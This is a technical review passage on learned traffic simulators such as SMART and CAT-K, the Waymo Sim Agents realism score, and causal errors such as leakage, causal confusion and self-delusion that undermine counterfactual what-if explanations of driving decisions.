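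The token vocabulary also determines how cars move. Once the network picks a token, the car makes that movement, whatever the condition of the road. SMART could therefore stop a car in too short a distance on a wet road, unless its input somehow showed that the road was wet and its training data contained enough wet-road driving.

### The network, the loss and sampling

For every vehicle, the network computes a probability for each of the 2,048 tokens using layers of attention, an operation that updates one element's representation with a weighted mix of information from others. One layer mixes in the vehicle's own past tokens, another the other road users within 50 metres, and a third the nearby road tokens. Because the network stacks several blocks of these layers, a vehicle 80 metres away can influence vehicle 0 indirectly, through something in between, but it must come within 50 metres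 to do so directly.

The training loss for motion is

$$-\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(k^i_t \mid \text{earlier tokens, map})$$

where $k^i_t$ is the token that matches what vehicle $i$ really did at step $t$. If the network gave that token a probability of 0.25, it adds 1.39 to the loss; at 0.5 it adds 0.69. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the recordings, once tokens have replaced exact positions. Wu and colleagues add a second loss for predicting each road token from the ones before it, so that the network learns how roads continue.

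To simulate, the program draws one token for each vehicle, moves all the vehicles, adds the new tokens to the history, and repeats. A step takes less than 10 milliseconds on average, so an eight-second rollout takes about 0.16 seconds. Running CEMA's hundred rollouts one after another would take about 16 seconds.

How the program samples tokens affects coverage. For their competition entry, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues sampled only from the 48 most likely tokens at each step, so the other 2,000 had zero probability. This cut-off keeps odd movements out of ordinary traffic. But if hard braking ranks sixtieth among vehicle 1's options, no rollout will include it, and CEMA can't be used to test whether it matters. Someone using the model for explanations should raise or remove the cut-off, and check that the extra movements are still plausible.

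### Fine-tuning on the model's own rollouts

During training, the network always continues a real history, but during a rollout it continues its own output. That output soon contains small errors that are absent from the recordings, and these lead to larger ones. This problem is usually called covariate shift or drift.

Letting the model drive during training and teaching it to return to the recorded path fails as a remedy when the model makes a different but sensible choice. If the recorded car turned left at a junction and the simulated one goes straight, training would teach it to swerve across the junction. When Zhang, Karkus and colleagues fine-tuned SMART on rollouts drawn at random from its five most likely tokens, its realism score fell from 0.7581 to 0.6478.

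Their own method, called Closest Among Top-K or CAT-K, keeps the rollout near the recording. For each vehicle and step, it works as follows.

1. The network computes its token probabilities, and the program keeps the $K$ likeliest tokens. For the competition entry, $K$ was 32.
2. From these, the program picks the token that brings the vehicle closest to its recorded next position, and moves the vehicle.
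3. As the training target, it takes the token from the whole vocabulary that would bring the vehicle closest to that recorded position.
4. It adds the new position to the history and goes on to the next step.

After the rollout, training uses the same loss as before, but the input is the model's own slightly wrong history and the targets are the corrective tokens. With $K = 1$ the vehicle would always follow the network's most probable token, and with $K$ equal to the whole vocabulary it would follow the recording as closely as the tokens allow.

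On the 2024 version of the competition's realism score, the model with 7 million parameters fine-tuned with CAT-K reached 0.7702. The original SMART of that size had 0.7591, and a version with 102 million parameters had 0.7614. A better-tuned SMART without CAT-K reached 0.7671, so CAT-K itself accounts for about 0.003 of the gain. Its effect on collisions may be more important. In a separate experiment with a model that drove only the ego vehicle, CAT-K reduced the collision rate by about a quarter, from 5.7 to 4.2 per cent.

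Later versions add reinforcement learning. In SMART-R1, by Pei and colleagues, the network generates complete rollouts, and each receives a reward based on how realistic it is. Training makes rollouts more likely if their reward is above 0.77 and less likely if it is below, and penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier version. A second round of CAT-K training follows, because reinforcement learning alone tends to make a model lose part of what it learned from the recordings.

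*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) rewards each rollout by how much the realism of the whole group drops when that rollout is left out. Both teams use the competition's realism score as the reward. This makes the score weaker evidence about their models, because training may have raised it without making the traffic more realistic.

### Running `remove` and `whatif` in SMART

None of the work on SMART includes AXIS-style queries, such as whether vehicle 0 would have changed lanes without vehicle 1, but SMART's step-by-step design makes them fairly simple to add.

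1. Choose a restart time before vehicle 1 has affected anyone. If vehicle 0 was already slowing down for it, its past tokens still show the slowing after vehicle 1 has gone.
2. Convert about a second of recorded motion before that time into tokens, and delete all of vehicle 1's.
3. Let SMART draw a token for each remaining vehicle. Let the real planner drive vehicle 0 for the same half-second, and find the token closest to what it did.
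4. Add all the tokens to the history and repeat until the end of the rollout.
5. Check whether vehicle 0's path matches the macro action "change left".
6. Run the scene many times in this way, and equally often with vehicle 1 still in it.

If vehicle 0 changes lanes in 28 of 32 runs with vehicle 1 and in 3 of 32 without it, vehicle 1 made a large difference in the simulator. It is important to use the real planner in the third step because SMART has learned from many drivers. The tokens it generates for vehicle 0 show what a typical driver might do in that situation, so they would be a poor basis for explaining one particular program's decision.

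A `whatif` query that keeps vehicle 0 in its lane from step 40 changes the third step. Every half-second, the program replaces vehicle 0's own choice of movement with a token that keeps it in the lane, while SMART continues to drive the others. The other vehicles have no information about the inserted movement until the next step, so they can't make room for it in advance. When the macro action ends, vehicle 0's own planner takes over again. SMART has no rewards, so separate code has to compute them.

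Someone must also choose which in-lane token to insert. One option is to follow a path from a hand-written lane-keeping controller. Another is to keep only the tokens that stay in the lane and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, so that 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The second option retains some natural variation in speed, but it looks only one step ahead, so the car may approach vehicle 1 from behind at a speed that a driver who had decided to stay in the lane would never have chosen.

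Agents can respond only at half-second steps, so a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres before its next token can take account of sudden braking ahead. Ahmadi and colleagues list this delay as a weakness of their SMART-based model. When a simulated emergency ends in a crash, the step length may therefore be the cause.

SMART has no input for goals either. AXIS's `add` query specifies a destination for the new vehicle, and a strict counterfactual needs one for vehicle 1. Ahmadi and colleagues added this input by fine-tuning SMART with goal positions. When the goal was a vehicle's recorded end point, the best version missed it by more than two metres in 9.2 per cent of cases, compared with 16.6 per cent without goals, and realism barely changed. Most of the tests used recorded end points, which are easier to reach than other destinations.

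*ECoSim* (2026) controls vehicles with sketched paths, text or a compact code for a style of behaviour. It makes counterfactual scenes by copying the behaviour of another vehicle in a similar situation. A real driver is therefore more likely to have driven that way, though perhaps not in response to the same neighbours.

### How much data these models needed

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, on which most of these models train, has about 487,000 training scenes of 9.1 seconds each, or about 51 days of traffic in total, with many vehicles in each scene. Training SMART on this dataset and fine-tuning the model with CAT-K took about 80 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, based on the time per round that Zhang, Karkus and colleagues report.

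More data and larger networks continue to reduce the loss. Wu and colleagues combined several datasets into 2.2 million scenes, with a billion motion tokens, and found that making the network ten times larger reduced the loss by about 30 per cent. The realism score improves much less with size, and differs only slightly between the 7-million and 102-million-parameter versions.

Variety is harder to quantify. A SMART model trained only on nuPlan scored 0.7210 on Waymo's scenes, which were recorded elsewhere, while the same design trained on Waymo data scored 0.7591. The nuPlan-trained model's closest rollouts were on average 2.6 metres from the recorded paths, compared with 1.4 metres for the Waymo-trained model. So the model generalises fairly well to new streets. But explanations require larger changes than a new street, because they involve a vehicle doing something that drivers in its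 position rarely do. Fifty-one days of ordinary traffic may contain very few examples of a car that stays behind a braking vehicle when the next lane is free.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

In the competition mentioned above, each simulator receives a map and one second of recorded motion and must generate 32 realistic joint futures, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page. Each future covers up to 128 road users for eight seconds, at ten steps per second.

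The score measures how probable the recorded future is under the simulator. Nobody can compute this directly for so many vehicles, so the organisers compare one feature at a time. For a vehicle's speed, they collect the values from all 32 futures and all 80 steps, 2,560 in total, and sort them into a histogram. If a quarter of these values fall into the same bin as the recorded speed at some moment, that moment gets 0.25. A geometric average over moments and vehicles gives the score for speed, and a weighted sum over ten features gives the realism score:

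$$\text{realism} = \sum_{d} w_d \Big[\prod_{(a,t)\in V} \hat{P}_{d,a}(k^*_{d,a,t})\Big]^{1/|V|}$$

Here $w_d$ is the weight of feature $d$, $\hat{P}_{d,a}$ is the histogram for vehicle $a$, $k^*_{d,a,t}$ is the bin containing the recorded value at step $t$, and $V$ is the set of vehicle-step pairs included in the score. The table gives the 2025 weights and SMART-R1's results, both from Pei and colleagues.

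| Feature | Weight | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.971 |
| Leaving the road | 0.25 | 0.955 |
| Distance to the nearest object | 0.10 | 0.392 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 | 0.830 |
| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 | 0.682 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | 0.982 |
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.387 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.408 |
| Turning speed | 0.05 | 0.522 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.05 | 0.661 |

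SMART-R1's total score was 0.7858, which ranked it first when Pei and colleagues submitted it in 2025. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because real drivers vary and its histograms would have to reflect that variation.

Ahmadi and colleagues report a higher score for RLFTSim, 0.7867, but they count the red-light feature as 1 for every model because older entries have no value for it. Doing the same for SMART-R1 adds $0.05 \times (1 - 0.982)$, or 0.0009, which brings its score to 0.7867 as well. Waymo announces no formal competition for 2026 on its *Challenges* page, although the leaderboards remain open.

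Scores from different years aren't comparable. SMART with 7 million parameters scored 0.6587 on the 2023 version, 0.7591 on the 2024 version and, after retraining, 0.7814 on the 2025 version. Changes in the scoring account for most of this rise. For a rough comparison, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 on the 2024 version for SUMO, a hand-written traffic simulator.

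The score has several gaps as a test of simulators used for explanation. It pools the steps of a rollout, so a simulated car that brakes two seconds too late can have nearly the same speed histogram as one that brakes on time, yet explaining a lane change depends on this order of events. Half of the weight also goes to collisions and leaving the road, which almost never happen in the recorded data.

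A high realism score doesn't guarantee few collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares SMART with policies trained mainly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725 for the best of these policies, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its trips. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore reports the rates of collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations separately.

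Most importantly, the challenge includes no interventions. Each simulator drives every vehicle itself and is scored only against what really happened. The *ReactSim-Bench* results for SMART suggest that a model can do well at this and much worse when somebody else controls one of the cars. The ranking also doesn't reward controllability. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) notes that models without controls dominate the top, while its own controllable model scored 0.7145. Ahmadi and colleagues suspect that the best scores have stopped rising partly because of flaws in the metric. For AXIS, a somewhat lower-ranked model that responds sensibly to overrides would be the better choice.

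### Learned world models

In reinforcement learning, learned simulators are called world models. A common type compresses the agent's observations into a short list of numbers, the latent state $z_t$, and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action, $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, together with the reward. The agent can then train on rollouts that the model generates. Unlike SMART, such a model needs no hand-made list of vehicles and positions, and it already predicts the rewards that CEMA's goal-based explanations require.

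However, a world model of this kind treats the other agents as part of the environment. The formula contains only the ego's action, so the other agents' policies become part of the transition function. A user can simulate what would have happened if vehicle 0 had stayed in its lane, but can't force vehicle 1 to keep its speed, because the model has no input for vehicle 1's action. The user can't easily remove vehicle 1 either, because no particular number in $z_t$ represents it. Models that generate future camera images have the same difficulty if they represent vehicle 1 only as a patch of pixels. A multi-agent version, $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a^1_t, \dots, a^N_t)$, takes every agent's action as input and needs a separate policy for each agent, as in the first of the three designs.

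Two studies have used world models to explain a single agent. In one, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023), Yu, Ruan and Xing learn which variables in the environment influence which others, and explain an action by following the chain of influences from it to later rewards. The chain can show a user why an action leads to reward several steps later, which a prediction of the next state alone would not.

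*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh et al., 2025) starts from the action the user expected. An ordinary world model can predict what would have followed from that action. The paper adds a reverse world model, which predicts how the situation would have had to differ for the agent to prefer it. For example, a passenger who expected her car to stay in its lane might learn that it would have stayed if the gap ahead had been longer. In a user study, these explanations improved people's understanding of the agent's policy. AXIS could find the passenger's answer only by trying one changed scene after another, and only if its language model generated a scene with a longer gap.

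## Why an accurate predictor can give wrong answers to what-if questions

A trajectory model can predict recorded traffic accurately and still be wrong about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Training rewards the model for matching what agents did, as do benchmarks such as Waymo's, but a what-if query forces an agent to do something it did not do in that situation. Low error on recorded behaviour supports the model's what-if answer only if its accuracy carries over to the forced action. It may not, because that action may be rare in the data or confounded with other causes of the outcome.

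Rare situations hardly affect a model's average error. Suppose that in one recording out of 1,000, vehicle 0 stays behind a braking vehicle 1 while the left lane is free. A model that is 5 metres off in that recording and perfect in all the others has an average error of 5 millimetres. But a `whatif` query that keeps vehicle 0 in its lane always produces the situation the model gets wrong.

Confounding is the problem in the example of the unrecorded traffic light, where two cars brake together although neither affects the other. More recordings help with rare situations, but under confounding they only make the estimate of a misleading correlation more precise. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) also warns that recorded driving does not uniquely determine how others would respond to actions the ego vehicle never took.

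### Reacting to a future nobody could see

A self-driving car's planner may need to predict how another driver will respond to a candidate manoeuvre. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) proposes a model that takes the car's entire planned path as input and predicts the other agents' paths. In training, the input is instead the path the car actually took.

A vehicle's recorded path is partly a response to the other agents. Suppose vehicle 1 gives way at a merge half the time, and vehicle 0 speeds up with probability 0.9 if vehicle 1 is giving way and 0.1 if it isn't. Vehicle 1 then gives way in 90 per cent of the recordings in which vehicle 0 speeds up, so an accurate predictor will give a 90 per cent chance that vehicle 1 gives way when vehicle 0 speeds up. But if a planner makes vehicle 0 speed up regardless of what vehicle 1 is doing, vehicle 1 will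 be giving way only half the time, unless it reacts to the acceleration.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, demonstrated this problem with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the human would normally go first. The robot plans to accelerate hard and cross ahead of the human. When they treated this plan as an observation, the model predicted that the human would always yield and that the cars would never collide. When they made the robot carry out the plan, the human sometimes didn't yield, and when he did, he braked much later.

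The prediction goes wrong because it treats the human as if he knew the robot's plan in advance. This is called leakage. To remove it, the predicted human may respond only to what the robot has already done. With $h_t$ and $r_t$ for the states of the human's and the robot's cars at step $t$, the correct distribution is

$$p(h_{1:T} \mid \mathrm{do}(r_{1:T}), h_0, r_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(h_t \mid h_{0:t-1}, r_{0:t-1})$$

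where "do" means that somebody forces the robot's path. Ordinary conditioning would put the robot's whole path, $r_{1:T}$, into every factor.

Tang and colleagues then looked for leakage in Trajectron++, a forecasting model that can take the ego's future path as an input. They divided the ego's next six seconds into three equal parts and used Shapley values to measure how much each part improved the predictions for the first two seconds. The last four seconds should contribute nothing, but they accounted for about 39 per cent of the reduction in average distance error. The information leaked through a part of the network that summarised all six seconds before making any predictions. When Tang and colleagues blocked this route, the contribution of the last four seconds fell to zero on average.

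Closing the leak also worsened the model's score on a measure of how improbable the real paths are under the model, where lower is better. The model scored 1.86 without the ego's future, 1.61 with the leak and 1.77 with the leak closed, so a benchmark based on this measure would rank the leaking model first. The distances involved were only about half a centimetre for each of the later parts, but most traffic in such datasets involves little interaction, and people are more likely to want explanations of scenes where cars do interact.

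Simulators that move all agents one step at a time, such as SMART, avoid this kind of leakage, but it can return when users control vehicles by text. *CaFe* (Tung, Phoolari and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle instructed to cut in late. In some simulators, the parts of the network that control other vehicles also have access to the instruction or the resulting plan, so the car behind slows down before the cut-in begins. If AXIS used such a simulator, vehicle 0 would brake before vehicle 1 moved, and AXIS's language model might infer that the cut-in was not the reason.

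To detect this leakage, Tung and colleagues run a scene twice with the same random numbers, first with the instruction and then without it. The second run replays the instructed vehicle's path from the first. Because that vehicle moves identically in both runs, any difference in the other vehicles' behaviour is leakage. In existing designs, leakage changed the paths of 23 to 83 per cent of nearby vehicles that had received no instruction.

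The CaFe simulator plans every scene twice, once with the instructions and once without. Each vehicle plans with its own instruction but is given only the instruction-free predictions for the others. A vehicle can still anticipate another car's turn when that car slows down and lines up for it. CaFe showed no measurable leakage and had a realism score comparable to other simulators', but it requires the second planning pass.

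### Cars that should not matter

The `remove` query depends on the assumption that deleting an irrelevant vehicle changes nothing important. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption on models that predict the path of a self-driving car. Five people watched each 20-second scene from Waymo's validation data and marked every road user who influenced the car. A road user counted as causal if even one person marked it. On average, only 13 per cent of the road users in a scene were causal by this generous standard.

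They then deleted all the others. Each model predicts six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the best of these and the real path. The error changed by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres per scene, or 25 to 38 per cent of its original size. The average error changed much less, because increases in some scenes partly cancelled out decreases in others. For a model called MultiPath++, it rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, as the error fell in 43 per cent of the scenes. The error changed little in most scenes, but it changed by more than a metre in a few, and by as much as 8 metres in some.

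The result is less worrying for AXIS because `remove` deletes one vehicle, whereas this test deleted most of the scene. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones, the error changed by 0.051 metres on average, compared with 0.145 metres for deleting the causal ones. If the real planner drives vehicle 0, the weakness affects only the modelled behaviour of the other vehicles. Still, removing a parked car could change how a simulated driver behaves even when the car should have no effect on that driver.

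Roelofs and colleagues suggest that a model may learn accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or that its training data may include few scenes with so little traffic. They add that some models seem to infer where the road is from the cars on it, even though they have a map. After the deletion, these models predict paths that break traffic rules.

The labels don't settle every case that matters for `remove`. If the self-driving car is behind a queue of five cars, labellers were told to mark only the car directly in front. In a reactive simulation, removing the car at the head of the queue should also change what happens, even though that car is unmarked. If two pedestrians block the road, removing either one has no effect, so even a perfect simulator would make both look irrelevant when AXIS removes them one at a time.

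Several methods have reduced the problem without solving it. Roelofs and colleagues randomly deleted some stationary road users during training, which lowered the relative change from 25.1 to 22.3 per cent and made the predictions more accurate. Using the human labels to choose what to delete helped less, lowering the change from 38 to 37 per cent in a separate experiment. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) adds a network that infers which agents influence which, and reduces attention to the rest. The model's accuracy dropped less than that of other models when non-causal agents were removed.

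More recent predictors have the same weakness. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each surrounding agent helped or harmed a prediction. A few agents helped, but many more did harm, and the two effects nearly cancelled out, so the predictions were only slightly better than if the model had ignored the surrounding agents. Which agents helped also varied between training runs of the same design, so two separately trained copies of a simulator could give different answers to the same `remove` query. It would be sensible to run important queries on several such copies.

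Jost and colleagues add a bottleneck that limits how much information about the surrounding agents reaches the rest of the network. Let $X_1$ be this information, $X_2$ the predicted vehicle's own past, $Y$ its future and $T$ the compressed version of $X_1$. Training minimises

$$-I(Y; T \mid X_2) + \beta\, I(X_1; T \mid X_2)$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards keeping what helps to predict $Y$, and the second penalises keeping anything else, with $\beta$ setting the balance. The models became more robust, and in many cases more accurate, without any human labels. But a bottleneck of this kind keeps whatever is useful for prediction. If the traffic light is missing from the data, vehicle 1's braking is useful for predicting vehicle 0's, so the false influence gets through.

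The usual evaluation of simulators can also miss errors in the agents that matter. Waymo's challenge scores only some of the road users in a scene, and sometimes leaves out ones that influence the self-driving car. When *Beyond Simulation* (2025) used the human labels to add the missing road users to the evaluation, some scenes that had seemed well simulated turned out to be worse.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

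A model that imitates drivers may confuse the effects of an action with its causes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images showing a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, however, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until somebody brakes.

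A vehicle's own past can have the same effect as the light. In an earlier driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, a network given the car's previous positions predicted held-out recordings better than one without them. But when the two networks drove, the one with the history averaged 6.49 collisions and the one without it averaged 3.38.

Learned traffic simulators also use each vehicle's history, which is another reason to restart a `remove` query before vehicle 1 has affected any other vehicle. If the query restarts later, a model with this fault may keep slowing vehicle 0 because it was already slowing, making it look as if vehicle 1 had no effect.

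To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues train one network with many combinations of its inputs hidden. They then either ask an expert what to do in the situations where the resulting policies disagree most, or let the policies act and see which do best. Neither can be done from recordings alone. Several later methods avoid asking the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recordings, but it deals only with imitators that copy their own previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state instead, which is easy in a laboratory but not on a public road. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked while acting, which requires eye tracking.

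Even a model that has learned all the correct probabilities can wrongly predict the results of its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box containing it, so every box opened in recordings of the expert contains the prize. A model trained on these recordings picks a box at random, because it has no information about where the prize is. It then predicts with certainty that its box contains the prize, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

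The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was. The model's choice is not. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the model observes afterwards. Treating the action as evidence gives the first expression below, and treating it as an intervention gives the second:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

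$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have chosen $a$. The model can still learn about $\theta$ from the results of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

Ortega and colleagues tested the repair on a gambling machine with five arms, where a model imitated an expert who usually pulls the best arm. When the model treated past actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs, in one case pulling it 19 times out of 20. It found the best arm in all three runs where it treated past actions as interventions.

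The same mistake can occur in a `whatif` query. In the earlier example of vehicle 1's hidden destination, seeing it brake raises the probability that it will turn right from 0.5 to 0.9. If AXIS makes it brake, the probability should stay at 0.5. But a model like SMART gets only a history in which vehicle 1 has braked, with no sign that AXIS forced it to. Once the override ends, the model will probably make vehicle 1 turn right, and AXIS will attribute the consequences of the turn to the braking.

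CEMA doesn't have this problem when one model generates everything in the scene. If that model generates braking for vehicle 1, a turn should then become more likely, because drivers who brake there usually turn. The problem can arise when the action comes from outside the model, as with an override, or when the hidden fact belongs to a world the model doesn't generate, as with the boxes.

To apply the repair, the simulator must represent the hidden fact in some way. For example, a simulator that takes each driver's destination as an input can keep vehicle 1's destination fixed while forcing the vehicle to brake. Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train the correct behaviour directly, in which the model acts and an expert then reveals what she would have done. Learning this from recordings alone was still an open problem when they wrote, because recordings don't show what the expert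 would have done after the model chose differently.

### Recordings shaped by past decisions

A recording depends on the decisions of whoever was in control when it was made. If a cautious self-driving car always leaves large gaps, its recordings show how people drive around a cautious car, so they may mislead an engineer testing a bolder one.

Video streaming has a version of this problem that researchers could study with real experiments. A streaming program downloads a video in short chunks and chooses the quality of each one. To test a new program, engineers often replay the network speeds recorded in old sessions. But the program used in those sessions affected the speeds. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so a program that chooses small, low-quality chunks tends to record lower speeds than the connection could have provided.

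*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) removed this bias with data from Puffer, a streaming service that randomly assigns each session to one of several programs. Random assignment gives the hidden network conditions the same distribution for every program, so any systematic difference in recorded speed must come from the programs' choices.

In the simplest case, the recorded speed is $a_k u$, where $u$ is the hidden condition of the connection and $a_k$ is the effect of choosing quality $k$. Suppose sessions average 2 megabits per second with small chunks and 3 with large ones. The average of $u$ is the same in both groups, so large chunks multiply the speed by 1.5. A moment recorded at 4 megabits per second with small chunks would therefore have reached 6 with large ones.

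CausalSim does this with neural networks, which can handle more complex relationships. One network estimates the hidden condition from the recorded speed and choice, and another predicts what happens next. A third uses the estimated condition to predict which program was running. Training penalises the first network when the third is correct, which pushes the first to remove any information about the program from its estimate.

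Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on programs left out of its training, using more than 230,000 sessions. They compared its predicted stall rates (the share of time viewers spend waiting for the video to load) with the real ones.

| Simulator | Error in the predicted stall rate |
|---|---|
| CausalSim | 2–28% |
| Replay of recorded speeds with a hand-written model | 49–68% |
| Ordinary neural network trained on the same sessions | 29–187% |

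Researchers also used CausalSim to improve one of the programs and then ran the new version on Puffer. Replay had predicted that the new version would stall 1.34 times as often as a rival program, while CausalSim had predicted that it would stall less. In the real trial, it stalled about 0.7 times as often as the rival.

This success is harder to repeat in traffic. The method requires that the action leave the hidden conditions unchanged. One viewer's choice of video quality doesn't change the network's capacity, but a car's braking changes what other drivers do. Those drivers' destinations might meet the requirement, but their later movements would not. A company could ethically randomise how much distance its cars keep, but not whether they brake hard in front of other people.

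Even with randomised data, Alomar and colleagues could check only overall distributions, because no real session ran twice under identical conditions. In an artificial test where they knew the right answer for each session, CausalSim was off by about 5 per cent and the two other simulators were off by about 10 per cent.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
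| Randomised data | Real experiments, limited to safe actions | Actions outside the experiment, and actions that change the hidden conditions |
| Causal labels | Several people per scene, who often disagree | Leakage, self-delusion and indirect influences |
| Hiding future information | A redesigned model that may score lower on accuracy | Confounding, and reliance on irrelevant agents |
| Treating forced actions as interventions | A model of the hidden goals or facts | Wrong goals, and goals nobody thought to include |
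| Known physics | Somebody has to write the equations and measure quantities such as grip | Every error in the modelled policies |

Known physics helps most after a forced action, because the vehicle then moves correctly even if no recording contains that action. But Alomar and colleagues found that a simulator given part of a system's dynamics can still make large errors in the rest. In a second experiment, a program assigned jobs of unknown size to eight servers of different speeds. CausalSim and an ordinary neural network both had the exact rules for how jobs queue, but the network's predictions of how long a job would take on another server had a median error of 124 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for CausalSim. Each job in the training data had run on only one server, so the network could predict those times perfectly by copying the recorded time.

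### Would more data be enough?

A large and varied collection of recordings might make special remedies unnecessary, and there is some evidence for this. When Roelofs and colleagues trained the same design on larger shares of the Waymo data, the predictions became more accurate and less sensitive to irrelevant agents. The *ReactSim-Bench* results also support the idea, since SMART caused far fewer at-fault collisions than replay even though it was trained only to imitate recorded traffic.

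More detailed recordings may help more than additional ones. If the data include whatever the driver was responding to, such as the traffic light or the destination, predicting and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues accept that self-delusion may be negligible when the observations reveal nearly everything relevant, but point out that if an influence remains hidden, even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events doesn't remove the error.

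The recent evidence against the reply is mixed in quality. *CausalDrive* (2026) tested whether neighbouring cars yielded when the ego car forced its way into a lane. They did so 12.5 per cent of the time in Vista, an earlier video-generating model, and 82 per cent in CausalDrive. But CausalDrive had received the instruction "Polite", and its developers had created the benchmark themselves. Nobody knows how often real drivers would have yielded. The instability that Jost and colleagues found is better documented, but they trained some of their models on only a fifth of the Waymo data, so more data might have reduced it.

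Relying on data alone is hardest to justify for leakage. Using the ego's future helps a model predict recorded traffic, so training on more recordings still rewards leakage. The review of traffic simulation suggests adding artificial ego deviations to the recordings, but then someone has to specify how the other drivers react, which is what the simulator is meant to predict.

SMART's low collision rate is also weaker evidence than it seems. A simulated driver that slows down for every parked car will rarely hit anything, but AXIS would still give the parked car as the reason for slowing down.

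## Modelling the other agents when there is no training data

A junction that opened last week has too little recorded traffic to train a trajectory model, so the other drivers' policies have to come from assumptions about how drivers behave and observations from the current episode.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys the methods for doing this, and Gyevnar and colleagues point to it as a source of models for CEMA. The table sorts the main methods by what someone must supply to use them, and adds game-theoretic equilibrium, which the survey covers only briefly.

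| Method | What somebody must supply | What the agent does after an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Action frequencies | Many observed actions | Follows the same habits as before |
| Types | A list of candidate policies | Whatever the likeliest candidates would do |
| Goal recognition | Possible goals, a reward and a planner | Takes a sensible route to the same goal |
| Recursive reasoning | Rewards and a depth of reasoning | Makes its best reply to what it expects of the others |
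| Equilibrium | Everyone's rewards | Depends on whether it knows about the intervention |

### Counting what an agent has done

The simplest way to rebuild a policy from observed actions is fictitious play, an idea from 1951. It assumes that an agent will take each action as often as it has so far. If vehicle 1 has braked in 3 of 20 half-second steps, the simulated vehicle brakes with probability 0.15 at each later step. This probability stays the same even if we remove the car it was braking for, so a simulator built on raw frequencies can't show one driver reacting to another.

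For the agents to react, the frequencies have to depend on the situation, and one episode contains too few situations to estimate them. If the prediction depends on the last four observations, each with five possible values, there are $5^4 = 625$ possible situations, but ten seconds of driving contain only 20 half-second decisions. An intervention is therefore likely to create a situation that never occurred in the episode. Case-based methods then copy what the agent did in the most similar recorded situation, but the modeller has to define "similar", because two moments with the same gaps between cars may differ in who has priority.

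One can also assume that the agent maximises a weighted sum of things it cares about, such as speed and comfort, and estimate the weights from its actions. A program can then predict what the agent would do in a new situation by computing which actions would maximise the sum. This works only if the agent is roughly rational, which goal recognition also assumes.

### Choosing among ready-made policies

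Even when an episode is too short to build a policy from, it may contain enough evidence to choose between existing ones. In type-based reasoning, the modeller starts with a list of complete policies, called types, that an expert wrote or a program learned in earlier encounters. Each type has a prior probability. After every observed action, the modeller applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each type's probability by the probability of that action under that type, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

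Suppose a courteous type brakes for a merging car with probability 0.8 and a pushy type with probability 0.2, and vehicle 1 is equally likely to be either at first. After vehicle 1 brakes for two merging cars, the probability that it is courteous is $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) \approx 0.94$. If an `add` query inserts a third merging car, the simulator uses the updated probabilities to draw vehicle 1's type for each rollout, and vehicle 1 brakes in about 76 per cent of them.

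The method can mislead when the types differ only in situations that the episode didn't contain. If no car had tried to merge, both types would have driven alike, and the probability would still be 0.5. The answer to the `add` query would then depend entirely on the prior, and a reader couldn't tell this from the rollouts.

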